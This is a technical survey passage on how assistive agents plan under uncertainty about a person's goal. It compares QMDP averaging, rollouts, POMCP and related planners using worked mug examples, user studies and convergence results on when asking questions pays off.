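In this setting the QMDP rule ranks offers by how likely they are to be acceptable, because an assistant that knew the goal would earn the same amount later whatever it offered now. When each goal allows only one acceptable action in each situation, the QMDP rule is optimal, because it is the same as Fern and colleagues' rule, which they prove is optimal in that case.

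An offer that someone can refuse without a penalty also works as a question. If the assistant could hold up mug A and put it back without one, it would learn the answer from the person's reaction and would have to try again only 40% of the time.

The theorem compares an assistant with one that knows the goal, so it does not show that explicit questions are worthless. With the four folders, a question can save at most 0.875, so a question with a cost of 1 is never worth asking. With 1,024 equally likely folders behind a series of two-way forks, every assistant that only makes offers loses 5 on average, and a question with a cost of 1 would be well worth asking. The guarantee also depends on refusals having no cost. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) say in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants* that a folder suggestion has no cost if the person does not accept it, which leaves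 out the time it takes to read.

### Two simple rules tried with people

Outside this class, Fern and colleagues used two heuristics. The first is the QMDP average, and the second replaces each known-goal value with a rollout, a simulation in which the assistant takes one action and the person then finishes alone.

Averaging and rollouts can disagree about whether to wait. Suppose a dish needs four more steps, the assistant and the person take turns, and the person needs one extra step to undo a mistake. The assistant is 60% sure of the next step. If it knew the dish, the person would have two steps to do whether the assistant started now or one turn later. Averaging gives the person 2 steps if the assistant waits and 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 if it acts, so the assistant waits. Rollouts give the person 4 steps if the assistant waits and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8 if it acts, so the assistant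 acts. Rollouts make the assistant quicker to act, but they also give questions no value, because the assistant never uses the answer in the simulation.

Twelve computer science graduate students tried both heuristics in two games. In one, they crossed a grid of 49 squares to collect wood, food or gold, and the assistant could open a door before each move. In the other, they cooked one of eight dishes. The table compares their total number of actions with the number needed without help.

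| Game | Heuristic | Actions without help | Actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | QMDP average | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Doors | Rollout | 750 | 339 | 55% |
| Kitchen | QMDP average | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |
| Kitchen | Rollout | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |

In the kitchen, the assistant that used the average tended to wait until its belief strongly favored one dish, as expected from the worked example. The kitchen result is also the more informative one, because the person there could not ignore the assistant's actions and the theorem does not apply.

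In the door game, opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. Better information could therefore have added at most 23 to 27 percentage points. Fern and colleagues used simulated people modeled on the participants to test how much of that gain look-ahead could achieve. Their deepest search raised the saving from 54% to 62% but increased the time per decision from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen task, search made no significant difference. The simulation favored search because the planner sampled from the same model that generated the simulated person's moves.

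In a replay of 810 real requests to open or save a file among 226 folders, a simulated user needed 1.37 clicks on average with an existing program that made one set of suggestions per request. The user needed 1.23 with an assistant that considered every folder and revised its suggestions after each move.

These results are good evidence for using simple rules where people keep moving and mistakes do little harm. They do not show how well an assistant that asked questions would have done.

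### A bottle that gives no signals

Javdani and colleagues cited *Pre- and Post-Contact Policy Decomposition for Planar Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (Koval, Pollard and Srinivasa, 2014) as evidence that averaging does about as well as seeking information. In that work, a robot hand pushes an object whose exact position it does not know, guided only by touch sensors. No person is involved. The main result favors planning for information, because the new method grasped the object faster and more often than a baseline. Koval, Pollard and Srinivasa (2016) identify that baseline as a QMDP policy in the journal version. Javdani and colleagues' description may fit the stage after first contact, when the sensors respond to more of the hand's movements, but it does not fit the overall result.

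*Configuration Lattices for Planar Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (Koval, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) shows how large the gap can be between the QMDP rule and planners that take information into account. In its simulations, a hand had to push a bottle into its palm. The bottle's sideways position was uncertain by about 10 cm, and the hand's two fingertip sensors detected only whether they were touching something. Under the QMDP rule, the hand pushed straight ahead and succeeded in fewer than 30% of runs. The other planners moved the hand sideways until the bottle touched a finger, then pushed it in. On cluttered tables, the best of them succeeded more than 90% of the time. It took up to 2.4 seconds to choose a 1 cm movement, compared with 1.6 millionths of a second for the QMDP policy.

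The dependence on evidence carries over to people. A bottle off to one side gives no signal until the hand moves toward it, so q is close to zero. People steering with a joystick push in different directions for different goals, so the bottle experiment is not evidence against averaging in their case. The person who has gone back to reading is much more like the bottle, because they give the assistant little evidence of their goal.

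The experiment also suggests a check that needs no search. DESPOT, the planner that Koval and colleagues used, starts with an upper and a lower bound on the value it can reach. In their first test, the upper bound was the QMDP score and the lower bound came from simulating the QMDP policy. A builder can compute both and compare them, since the best possible result lies in between. In the mug problem with q = 0.8, the upper bound is 9.5 and the lower bound is about 9.4, so no planner can do much better than the QMDP policy. With q = 0.1, the lower bound is 5, and the gap of 4.5 means that a better planner might be worth having. Asking would actually add 4. The check requires exact known-goal values and a simulated person who reveals as much as a real one.

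### Searching for scenes that break the rule

User studies cover only a few arrangements of objects. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020), in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, used an automated search to find scenes in which hindsight optimization fails. A simulated person steered a robot arm toward one of two or three bottles. The search sorted scenes into a grid by the distance between the bottles and the error in the person's path. For each cell it kept the scene in which the robot took longest, up to a 10-second limit, then made small changes to the kept scenes to find worse ones. With two bottles, it filled 63% of the grid, compared with 48% for random sampling. A run of 10,000 scenes took about 20 minutes on a 64-core processor, which is short enough for a builder to run one before a user study.

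Some failures were predictable, such as when a person steered very unsteadily and guided the robot to the wrong bottle. Others happened when one bottle stood behind the other and the person's steering was nearly perfect. The robot stopped at the front bottle and stayed there while the person kept steering toward the one behind.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to the cost per step, which falls near a target, so time spent beside the front bottle counts as evidence that the person wants it. With α at 0.5, ten idle steps at half the distance δ raise the robot's belief in that goal from 0.5 to 0.92. The simulated person also pushed more gently near each point on their path, and the robot's pull canceled the push. The person could free the arm with full force on the joystick, but would have to fight the robot to do it. Removing the falling part of the cost fixed both examples they examined,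 and they reproduced some of the failures on a real arm.

These scenes suggest that steady input is not always enough, since the person gave input throughout. But planning for questions would not have prevented the errors, because the robot was confident and wrong, and a planner using the same belief would assign little benefit to asking. In the mug problem, at a belief of 0.99, fetching is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest changing the belief or the costs instead, by tying δ to the distance between the objects, penalizing extreme confidence, or allowing for the person changing their goal.

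### People who react to the assistant

Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, dropped the assumption that the assistant's actions don't affect the person's goal. In their task, a person uses a joystick to direct a robot arm to clear two bottles from a table. The robot knows which bottle is better to take first, for example because the other is too heavy. If the robot visibly heads for the better bottle, the person may switch to it. The probability of switching is the person's adaptability, which the robot has to learn along with the goal.

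In their model, the better bottle earns 11 and the other 10, and the robot loses 0.32 for each step on which it openly disagrees with the person. In a simplified version, half of all people switch at the first sign of disagreement and the rest never do. Disagreeing once then gains 0.5 × 1 − 0.32 = 0.18 on average, compared with always going along. QMDP also gives disagreeing a score of 0.18, but it gives going along a score of 0.34, which is calculated as if the robot will know after one step who is adaptable and will then disagree only with those people. Going along reveals nothing about how a person responds to disagreement, so a robot using QMDP keeps going along until it is too late to change.

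Nikolaidis and colleagues could solve their full model with a near-exact planner because the model had only 520 states. They then compared three robots with 51 participants, who each did the task three times. Each participant chose a bottle, and the researchers made the other bottle the better one. One robot always went for the better bottle, another always followed the person, and the third used the model of adaptability.

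With the third robot, 12 of 16 people took the better bottle at least once, compared with 2 of 17 who changed bottles with the robot that followed them. Its average reward was between those of the other two robots and differed significantly from both. People trusted it more than the robot that ignored them (p = 0.010). Its trust ratings did not differ significantly from those of the robot that followed them, though a moderate drop could go undetected in groups this small.

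The study shows that learning how people react can help, at least when the robot has better information than they do. The researchers decided which bottle was better, so participants gained nothing real by switching. They also told people in both groups with an adaptive robot that it "has a mind of its own", which may have made disagreement easier to accept. Builders have less reason to learn how adaptable people are if their assistant has no grounds for changing people's minds.

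### What a question costs the person

None of the robot-arm studies tested the prediction by Javdani and colleagues that questions would frustrate people. Fern and Tadepalli instead avoided questions because people and computers lack a common language. That objection was stronger in 2010, before assistants such as CLIPS could interpret spoken instructions. The trust ratings for the robot that sometimes disagreed suggest that people will tolerate some probing, but pushing against a joystick interrupts people differently than a spoken question does.

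The mug problem shows how much frustration it would take to change the decision. If asking a question carries a penalty of c, asking is worth 10 − c, and it is the best choice when c is below both 8 and 0.5/q. When q is 0.1, asking is still worthwhile with a penalty of up to 5, five times the original figure. When q is 0.4, the limit is only 1.25, so mild irritation is enough to make waiting better. Frustration is therefore a weak argument for staying silent unless people already reveal a good deal about what they want without being asked, as they do with a joystick.

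A single fixed penalty for asking may also be wrong, since people probably mind the tenth question of the day more than the first. The builder can include a count of recent questions in the state and raise the penalty as the count grows. To set the starting penalty, the builder can run a pilot study in which people choose between answering a question and waiting a given number of seconds for the assistant to work out the answer. The delay at which they have no preference gives the penalty in seconds of waiting.

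## Searching over what might be learned: POMCP

If these checks suggest that questions could help, the assistant needs a planner that works out what it would do after each possible reply, without comparing every possible plan. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced partially observable Monte Carlo planning (POMCP), which simulates a sample of possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have done well so far. It needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a next state, an observation and a reward, rather than a table of transition and observation probabilities. For an assistant, the human model is a large part of that simulator.

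### The algorithm

POMCP builds a tree of histories. The root is the present moment, and each branch is an action by the assistant followed by a reply from the person. A reply is anything the person does, including doing nothing. For each history h, the tree stores N(h), the number of simulations that have passed through it. For each action a available at h, it also stores N(ha), the number of those simulations that took a, and V(ha), their average total reward from that point on.

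In a hidden-goal problem, each simulation has six steps:

1. Draw a goal from the belief and keep it for the whole simulation.
2. Starting at the root, choose an action with the UCB1 formula below.
3. Let the human model produce the person's reply under the drawn goal, and follow the matching branch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the simulation reaches a history that is not yet in the tree, then add that history as a new node.
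5. Run a rollout from the new node, in which a simple policy, such as choosing at random, picks the assistant's actions until the task ends or the simulation reaches a depth limit.
6. Go back up the path and update the count and average of every action taken on it.

The UCB1 formula comes from research on gambling machines with unknown payouts. It picks the action with the highest value of

V(ha) + c · √( ln N(h) / N(ha) )

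and tries any untried action first. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search takes the action and grows slowly while the search takes others, so an action that did badly at first through bad luck gets another chance. The constant c is in the same units as the reward. Silver and Veness set it to the difference between the highest return in trial runs with c = 0 and the lowest return in sample rollouts.

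For an assistant, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
choose_action(s, h, belief):
    repeat until time runs out:
        draw a goal g from the belief
        simulate(s, g, h, 0)
    return the action a with the highest V(ha)

simulate(s, g, h, depth):
    if the task is over or depth is at the limit: return 0
    if h is not in the tree:
        add h, with N(ha) = 0 and V(ha) = 0 for every action a
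        return rollout(s, g, h, depth)
    a = an untried action, or else the one with the highest UCB1 value
    s', z, r = simulator(s, g, a)      # z is the person's reply
    R = r + γ · simulate(s', g, haz, depth + 1)
    N(h) = N(h) + 1
    N(ha) = N(ha) + 1
    V(ha) = V(ha) + (R − V(ha)) / N(ha)
    return R
```

Here haz is the history h followed by action a and reply z. When time runs out, the assistant takes the action with the highest average at the root, not counting the bonus, and sees the person's real reply. The node for that action and reply becomes the new root, and the planner discards the rest of the tree.

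### Twelve simulations of the mug problem

In the two-mug problem, the belief puts probability 0.6 on A, and the person gives no sign of the goal unless asked. Suppose c is 20, rollouts choose actions at random, and a first simulation has already created the root. The next twelve simulations could go as follows.

| | Goal drawn | First action | What happens next | Return | New average for that action |
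|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Fetch A | Task ends | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | A | Fetch B | Task ends | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | B | Ask | Reply "B", new node, rollout fetches A | −11 | −11 |
| 4 | A | Wait | No reaction, new node, rollout fetches A | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | B | Fetch A | Task ends | −10 | 0 |
| 6 | A | Wait | No reaction, tree tries fetching B | −10.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | A | Fetch A | Task ends | 10 | 3.3 |
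| 8 | B | Fetch A | Task ends | −10 | 0 |
| 9 | A | Wait | No reaction, tree tries asking, reply "A", new node, rollout fetches B | −11.5 | −4.2 |
| 10 | A | Fetch B | Task ends | −10 | −10 |
| 11 | B | Ask | Reply "B", tree tries fetching B | 9 | −1 |
| 12 | A | Ask | Reply "A", new node, rollout fetches A | 9 | 2.3 |

After simulation 3, asking looks like the worst action because the random rollout ignored the person's answer and fetched the wrong mug. With c = 0, there would be no exploration bonus, and the search would not try asking again while any other action had a higher average. By simulation 11, the bonus has raised the UCB1 value of asking to 19.3, compared with 15.2 for fetching A, so the search asks again. This simulation reaches the node for "asked, and the person said B", which is already in the tree, so the search can now choose an action for that answer.

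Random rollouts average −0.75 whatever the person has said, so at first asking looks worth about −1.75, less than the 2 for fetching A. As more simulations pass through the two answer nodes, the search learns to fetch A in one and B in the other, and the average for asking rises toward 9.

After twelve simulations, asking has the highest average, but that is partly luck. If the last rollout had fetched B instead of A, the average for asking would be −4.3, and fetching A would have the highest average, 0. With enough simulations, the averages approach the true values, and asking has the highest true value, 9.

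### Why the plan cannot use knowledge the assistant lacks

The drawn goal determines the person's replies and the rewards, but the search chooses the assistant's actions using only the statistics stored at the current history. When the assistant waits and the person keeps reading, simulations with goal A and goal B reach the same node. Fetching A from there still averages only 2, so the best action at that node is to ask, and waiting gets its true value of 8.5 instead of its QMDP score of 9.5.

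After a question, the two groups of simulations receive different answers and reach different nodes, so the plan can differ between them. If a programmer built a separate tree for each goal and averaged the results, the plan in each tree would fetch the right mug after waiting, and the estimate would again be 9.5.

The search also handles unreliable answers. If the reply is correct 85% of the time, some simulations with goal B get the answer "A" and share a node with those whose goal is A, so the averages at that node account for wrong answers. The search can also try a second question there. With follow-up questions, the best plan is to ask until one answer has come up two more times than the other, which is worth about 6.7, compared with 6 for asking once and then fetching.

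A rollout can reintroduce the QMDP error if its policy uses the drawn goal. Suppose a builder saves time by making rollouts fetch whichever mug the goal specifies. A new node reached by waiting k times then gives a return of 10 − 0.5k, as though the assistant had learned the goal by waiting. Asking first gives 9, so waiting looks better until the tree contains a chain of more than two waits. With a penalty of 0.1 per wait, the chain would have to be longer than ten.

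Silver and Veness proved that POMCP's values approach the best achievable values as the number of simulations grows, given a correct belief, a finite horizon and a suitable c. They treated each history as a state of an ordinary MDP, where the same result already held for tree search. The guarantee doesn't cover how good the choice is after a finite number of simulations, which is all an assistant can run.

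### Updating the belief by simulation

POMCP can also use the simulator to track the belief. It represents the belief as a set of particles, each a sampled hidden state. After the assistant acts and sees the person's real reply, the planner draws a particle, simulates the same action, and keeps the resulting state only if the simulated reply matches the real one. It repeats this until it has enough particles.

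For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 particles have goal A and 400 have goal B, and the person answers "B" with the same 85% reliability. About 90 of the A particles and 340 of the B particles would produce that answer. Goal B's share is then 340 / 430, or 0.79, which matches Bayes' rule. Refilling the set to 1,000 takes about 2,300 draws, since 43% of them match. If the person did something that had a one-in-a-thousand probability under the model, refilling the set would take about a million draws.

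The set can also lose a goal. A goal with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of getting none of 1,000 particles, in which case no later evidence can restore it. Silver and Veness deal with this by adding altered copies of existing particles after each real step. In a hidden-goal problem with a short list of goals, a builder can avoid this by computing the belief exactly with Bayes' rule and using POMCP only for the search.

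### What the tree adds

To test the search, Silver and Veness compared POMCP with a planner that runs rollouts for each possible action but builds no tree. In one test, rocksample, a simulated Mars rover has to find out which rocks are valuable, sample them and leave the map. Both planners had one second per action and the same hints about sensible moves. The table gives the average discounted reward. SARSOP is a planner that works from the exact probabilities and had about 1,000 seconds to compute in advance.

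| | 7 × 7 grid, 8 rocks | 11 × 11 grid, 11 rocks | 15 × 15 grid, 15 rocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 12,544 | 247,808 | 7,372,800 |
| Rollouts only | 9.46 | 8.70 | 7.56 |
| POMCP | 20.71 | 20.01 | 15.32 |
| SARSOP | 21.39 | 21.56 | too large to run |

The tree roughly doubled the reward in all three versions. It added little in a game of Battleship with about 10¹⁸ states. Silver and Veness explain that the actions in Battleship differ only slightly in value, while the returns vary a great deal. Adding a tree to an existing rollout planner, like the second heuristic of Fern and colleagues, should therefore help much more in some tasks than in others.

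### A partner in Cops and Robbers

None of those tests involved helping a person. *POMCoP* (Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2012) used POMCP to control a sidekick, a computer-controlled partner in a video game. In Cops and Robbers, the person and the sidekick each move a cop through a maze with several robbers in it. They catch a robber only when both cops stand on its square, so they have to chase the same one. Some doors open in one direction only, and a sidekick that goes through the wrong one can face a long detour or trap itself. The sidekick sees the whole maze but doesn't know which robber the person is after. It can move, pass or ask.

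Macindoe and colleagues ran the game 100 times on each of five maps. Their planner, POMCoP, ran 50,000 simulations for each move in under two seconds. Questions were useful mainly when the sidekick would otherwise have had to choose a one-way door without knowing the target. Without the option to ask, POMCoP did nearly as well by waiting to see where the person went. That makes sense in a chase, where the person moves on every turn and soon shows which robber they want, but it would not carry over to someone who goes back to reading.

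POMCoP lost its lead over QMDP when its human model predicted the person poorly. It is more vulnerable to such errors than an averaging planner that uses the human model only to update the belief, because it relies on the model at every step of every simulation. Macindoe's (2013) doctoral thesis on the same game, *Sidekick Agents for Sequential Planning Problems*, gives an example from tests of simpler planners. On one map, the sidekick correctly inferred that the target was the yellow robber and went through a door to the east, expecting the other cop to go west and cut the robber off. The simulated player followed the sidekick through the door instead, and the two had to chase the robber around the maze. The sidekick knew the goal but wrongly predicted how the player would pursue it.

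One setting of the thesis's own POMCP sidekick uses the drawn goal in the way described above. In rollouts, the sidekick was twice as likely to choose moves that brought it closer to the simulated person's target. This makes rollouts more realistic once the sidekick knows the target, but at the edge of the tree it makes the sidekick act partly as if it already knew the target.

### Did QMDP commit too early?

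Macindoe and colleagues attribute QMDP's weaker results to its committing to one robber too early. At a one-way door, QMDP's averaging rule does not generally predict early commitment. Suppose catching the robber takes 10 more steps if the sidekick picks the right door and 30 if it picks the wrong one, and that passing takes 1 step. At 50/50, going through a door takes 20 steps on average. The rule scores passing at 11 steps, because it assumes the sidekick will know the target one step later. The sidekick therefore passes until it is more than 95% sure of one target.

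On open floor, where a wrong step adds only two steps to the path, the rule does commit early, as it did in the corridor with a mug at each end. But these mistakes should not produce a large gap unless there are many of them.

The results in the thesis are closer to what the rule predicts. Macindoe ran QMDP and three other simple planners 1,000 times each on what appear to be the same five maps. On maps 4 and 5, QMDP waited for the player to show the target. Waiting gave it the best overall result on map 4 but made the chase longer on map 5, because the simulated player went up the central corridor when the sidekick did not move first. The planner that committed early was the one that acts on the most likely target. It picked a robber arbitrarily when several were equally likely.

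QMDP could still have committed early in the 2012 tests for several reasons. A few random moves by the player could have pushed the belief past the threshold, and passing could have scored poorly because the robbers keep moving. The two versions of QMDP could also have used different human models. The paper doesn't include enough information to choose between these explanations. A reader would need the sidekick's belief, and its scores for passing and moving, when it went through the door.

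The thesis does explain why QMDP never asked. Asking takes two steps, one for the question and one for the answer, while passing takes one, so the QMDP rule prefers to pass, as in the mug problem. Macindoe argues more broadly that a planner that assumes full knowledge will never give up reward to get information. The tiger problem showed that this is true of a planner that acts on the most likely state but not of the QMDP rule.

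### Cheaper ways to consider a question

The other two planners in the thesis try to value information without a full search. One looks a single step ahead, working out the new belief after each possible reply, and then assumes that the uncertainty will disappear. On maps 2 and 5, it sometimes asked the same question endlessly. The simulated player's answers were slightly unreliable, so one answer never made the sidekick sure enough to go through the door, and asking again looked best on the next turn. POMCP also simulates its own later choices, so it values the first question less if it would have to keep asking.

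The last planner asks when the best action differs between goals. For each action, it adds up the probabilities of the goals for which that action is best, and it gathers information if the entropy of these totals is above 0.6. On map 5, the sidekick asked on its first turn and then took the best path almost every time. On map 1, which had no doors, it asked just over once per game and did no better than the best of the other planners. The planner clearly outperformed QMDP only on maps 3 and 5.

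In the mug problem, this planner asks at a belief of 0.6 but fetches mug A at 0.9, where asking is still the better choice. Like a bonus for reducing uncertainty, the threshold ignores how bad a mistake would be. It can suit a task in which all mistakes are about equally bad, and a builder can try it before turning to tree search.

### When the assistant does not know what the person can do

A simulation can draw a goal from the belief, along with any other hidden fact that affects what the person does. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) extended POMCP to a robot and a person who do not know each other's abilities and cannot talk about the goal.

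Wrong assumptions about ability lead to wrong conclusions about goals. Suppose a person is filling one of two shopping lists, only one of which includes a bottle of cleaner, and the robot thinks both are equally likely. The robot assumes that the person can pick up the bottle and, if it is on their list, would leave it on a given turn with probability 0.3. If the person leaves the bottle, the robot's belief in that list falls to 0.23 after one turn and 0.08 after two. But if the person can't pick up the bottle, leaving it is not evidence about the list, and the belief should have stayed at 0.5.

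The planner, TICC-MCP, adds three things to the visible state: the person's goal, the person's abilities, and what the person believes about the robot's abilities. It stores abilities as counts of successes and failures. With nine successes and one failure, the estimated chance of success is 0.9, and two more failures reduce it to 0.75. Each simulation samples all the hidden parts together.

TICC-MCP builds its model of the person during the search, so it does not need one written in advance. At each node, the tree stores a separate value for each of the person's actions under each possible goal, and the simulated person chooses among those actions with UCB1. This assumes that the person plans well for their own goal. The values are rough at first, so early in a search the simulated person acts partly at random.

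The robot also earns an extra reward for how accurately the person judges its abilities, measured as the overlap Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ) between the true probabilities and the person's estimates. If the robot can never pick up sweets and the person thinks it succeeds half the time, the overlap is 0.5. If the person's estimate falls to 0.25, the overlap rises to 0.75. The robot can gain by showing that it cannot do something, for instance by hovering over the sweets. Lee and colleagues added the reward because what the person learns about the robot stays useful in later rounds. A planner that plans only to the end of the current round would miss that benefit, much as an assistant that treats each day's drink as a separate episode misses the benefit of asking.

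In simulations, the robot began by assuming that the person could do everything. It learned for five rounds, and Lee and colleagues then measured its reward over five more. Across 50 runs at each setting, TICC-MCP earned more on average than standard POMCP, whether the researchers varied the number of simulations, items or shopping lists. The largest version of the task had more than 10¹⁰ visible states.

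Lee and colleagues then recruited 28 people to do the task with a real robot, half with each planner, and analyzed data from 24. The person couldn't pick up the cleaner, the robot couldn't pick up the sweets, and neither could finish a list alone in the six turns allowed. Over the last three of five rounds, people working with TICC-MCP earned significantly more (p = 0.002), though the fourth was the only individual round with a significant difference. They also reported more trust in the robot (p = 0.037), but their answers to the other three survey questions did not differ significantly. The trust result would not be significant either under the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that Lee and colleagues used to correct for multiple comparisons of the rewards.

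The study shows that modeling abilities can help, but it does not separate the effect of the ability model from that of the extra reward, because the standard planner lacked both. It also did not test questions about the goal, since the robot could not ask for the shopping list.

### When the assistant does not know the person's biases

People may also turn down help for reasons unrelated to their goals. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, built an assistant that starts without knowing the person's reward function or decision-making biases. "Zero-shot" means the assistant has never seen the person work on the problem. The assistant suggests an action, and the person decides whether to take it.

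In their human model, the person first picks an action of their own, with better actions more likely. They then switch to the suggestion with a probability that depends on how much better it looks to them:

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · difference in Q-value))

With β = 20, a typical value in one of their experiments, a suggestion that looks better by 0.1 has an 88% chance of success, and one that looks worse by 0.1 has a 12% chance. In this model, a bias changes the Q-values the person sees or the options they consider.

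The planner draws reward parameters and biases at the start of each simulation and keeps both until the end. A refusal then counts as evidence about both. If someone planning a day out rejects a distant museum, they may dislike museums or dislike changing their route. Suggesting a museum close to the route would help tell these apart, and the search can include what the reply would reveal in that suggestion's value. De Peuter and Kaski cite earlier work showing that observations cannot always separate a person's biases from their rewards.

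The first experiment simulated planning a day trip from 100 possible places, and was run 75 times. About half of the simulated people refused to consider adding any place more than 500 meters from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski compared the assistant with several alternatives, including one that first asked the person to choose between pairs of trips and then planned the whole day itself. From 18 interactions onward, the assistant's advice led to significantly better trips than any of the alternatives. A version that could also change the trip directly was ahead from 8 interactions. Versions that assumed everyone or nobody had this bias did significantly worse after 11 interactions than the one that inferred it.

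In the second experiment, the person decided at each of 50 steps how much of three products to make, and tended to overestimate or underestimate demand. The table gives the average discounted reward over 20 runs.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
| No help | 123.7 |
| Watch the person, then take over | 165.6 |
| Take over, but hand back control when unsure | 163.1 |
| Advice, with the option to act directly | 175.0 |
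| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Take over, knowing the true rewards | 187.6 |

Advice alone performed almost as well as a machine given the person's exact goal. It also required the person's attention at every step, and for low levels of effort, taking over from the start was better.

De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage to the person's ability to ignore bad advice, whereas a bad direct action takes effect. The same property protects the simple rule of Fern and colleagues, whose guarantee depends on the person being able to refuse help without penalty. It also makes the experiments weaker evidence for search itself. The day-trip planner ran 750,000 simulations for each suggestion but looked only two steps ahead, so a reply could improve only the next suggestion. None of the comparisons included an assistant that gave advice under the QMDP rule, which would have shown how much the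 search for information added. All the people were simulated with the same kind of human model that the assistant used to plan.

Each extra unknown also makes the search harder. Ten possible goals and ten possible biases make 100 combinations, and the planner has to cover them all without running more simulations. The number of possibilities grows faster still when the assistant can't see the whole situation. *Combining a Meta-Policy and Monte-Carlo Planning for Scalable Type-Based Reasoning* (2023) considers partners whose type, past observations and surroundings are all hidden, and describes a belief space that grows exponentially.

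## When tree search also fails to ask

Silver and Veness's proof applies as the number of simulations grows without limit, but an assistant may have only a second to choose its action. In that time POMCP can try a question once, get a poor result and never return to it. If the simulated replies never repeat, a common version of the search can also turn into the QMDP rule, however long it runs.

### A question the search tries only once

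In the mug problem, suppose that rollouts fetch one of the two mugs at random. The choice doesn't depend on the answer to an earlier question, so a rollout after asking earns 0 on average, and asking first looks worth −1. Fetching mug A looks worth 2, waiting −0.5 and fetching mug B −2. Suppose also that the builder averages many rollouts at each new node, so the first estimates are close to these values.

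After trying each action once, the search goes back to fetching A. With c = 1, the UCB1 value of asking after N simulations is −1 + √(ln N). The value of fetching A stays just above 2, because the search takes that action so often that its bonus is tiny. The search tries asking again when √(ln N) is slightly above 3, after about 9,750 simulations.

The second try may not help either. If the person gives the other answer this time, the search opens another new node, a random rollout again doesn't use the answer, and the estimate stays at −1. The third try then comes after about 66 million simulations.

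These numbers depend on the exploration constant c. With c = 2, the search asks again after 32 simulations, and with c = 3, after 12. With c = 0.5, it needs about 4 × 10¹⁵, which would take more than a century at a million simulations a second. An action whose estimated value is Δ below the best gets about (c/Δ)² · ln N tries in N simulations. Silver and Veness's rule for setting c would give about 20 here, which avoids the problem. But a large constant spreads simulations almost evenly over the actions, and in a bigger task this leaves too few to evaluate the later steps of any plan.

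With a single rollout per node, luck matters more. If the rollout after the first question fetches the right mug, asking scores 9 and the search tries it again immediately. If it fetches the wrong one, asking scores −11, and with c = 1 the search would not try it again until after about 10⁷³ simulations.

A search can avoid trying any action too rarely by choosing actions uniformly at random. *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters* (2026) proves that the error from a limited number of simulations then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of simulations for each first action. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many simulations. But the search spends as much effort on hopeless actions as on promising ones.

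### Answers that pay off late

In the mug problem, the assistant uses the answer to its question on the next turn. Pokharel (2024) argues in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* that POMCP does worst when many steps separate learning something from using it. One of the examples is computer assistance, where a system should find out early what the person is trying to do, even if the answer matters only much later.

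In the preprint's test problem, the agent starts in one of two long hallways that look the same, and it does not know which. At the far end, a star worth 100 is on one side and a trap worth −100 is on the other, with the sides swapped between the two hallways. A short side passage leads to a spot where the agent can see which hallway it is in. Every other action has a reward of −1.

From that spot the agent needs at least eight more correct actions to reach the star. With five actions to choose from, there are 390,625 sequences of that length, so a random rollout will rarely show that the detour was useful. In Pokharel's experiments, POMCP never took the side passage, so it had to guess at the end. In the tiger problem, by contrast, the reward is so close that Pokharel counts at most 16 trajectories to check.

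### Replies that never repeat

The other failure occurs when the person's replies are continuous, such as joystick readings. A simulator will almost never draw the same reading twice, so every simulation that waits for the person's input opens a new branch. The tree never grows past its first layer, and the planner relies on rollouts alone.

Builders often limit this with progressive widening, which allows an action at most k · Nᵅ different replies after N tries. Once the search reaches that limit, it reuses earlier replies. With k = 5 and α = 1/15, settings from one experiment, the limit is 5 replies at first and about 8 after 1,000 tries. The tree can now grow deeper, but *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2017) shows that progressive widening creates a new problem.

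Suppose that waiting in the mug problem gives the assistant a reading of the person's hand position, which is unrelated to the mug they want. One simulation draws goal B and a reading of 0.1372. That reading gets its own branch, which holds a single particle with goal B. Later simulations that reuse the branch take their goal from that particle, so in the search, fetching B after a reading of 0.1372 always earns 10. Every other branch also holds one particle, and fetching that particle's mug always earns 10. Waiting therefore looks worth 9.5, its QMDP score. Asking is worth 9, so the assistant waits.

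Sunberg and Kochenderfer prove that a version of POMCP with progressive widening converges to the QMDP scores. The proof has three steps:

1. If the replies have a finite probability density, the simulator draws a different reply every time, with probability one. Each node after a reply therefore holds exactly one particle.
2. A history is then only a label for one fully known state. Replacing each node's set of particles with that state changes nothing that the algorithm does.
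3. The algorithm that remains is an existing tree search for ordinary MDPs, running on a problem where everything becomes visible after the first action. Auger and colleagues had proved in 2013 that this search finds the optimal values, and for this problem those are the QMDP scores.

The argument holds for a modified algorithm, in which Sunberg and Kochenderfer replaced the exploration bonus, dropped rollouts, changed how the search picks a reply to reuse and varied the constants with depth. They also assume that the hidden state is continuous, whereas an assistant usually has a list of goals. The first step of the argument needs only continuous replies, so the single particles appear with a list of goals too. The guaranteed convergence is very slow. With a search depth of three, halving the error bound takes about eight million times as many simulations. The theorem therefore establishes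 what the estimates converge to, and the evidence that ordinary versions behave the same way within a second comes from experiments.

### Weighted particles

The same paper's remedy, POMCPOW, lets a branch collect particles from many simulations. When a simulation reaches the limit on replies and reuses an old one, the planner adds the newly simulated state to that reply's branch, weighted by the probability density of the reply under that state. It then draws a particle from the branch in proportion to the weights and continues from there.

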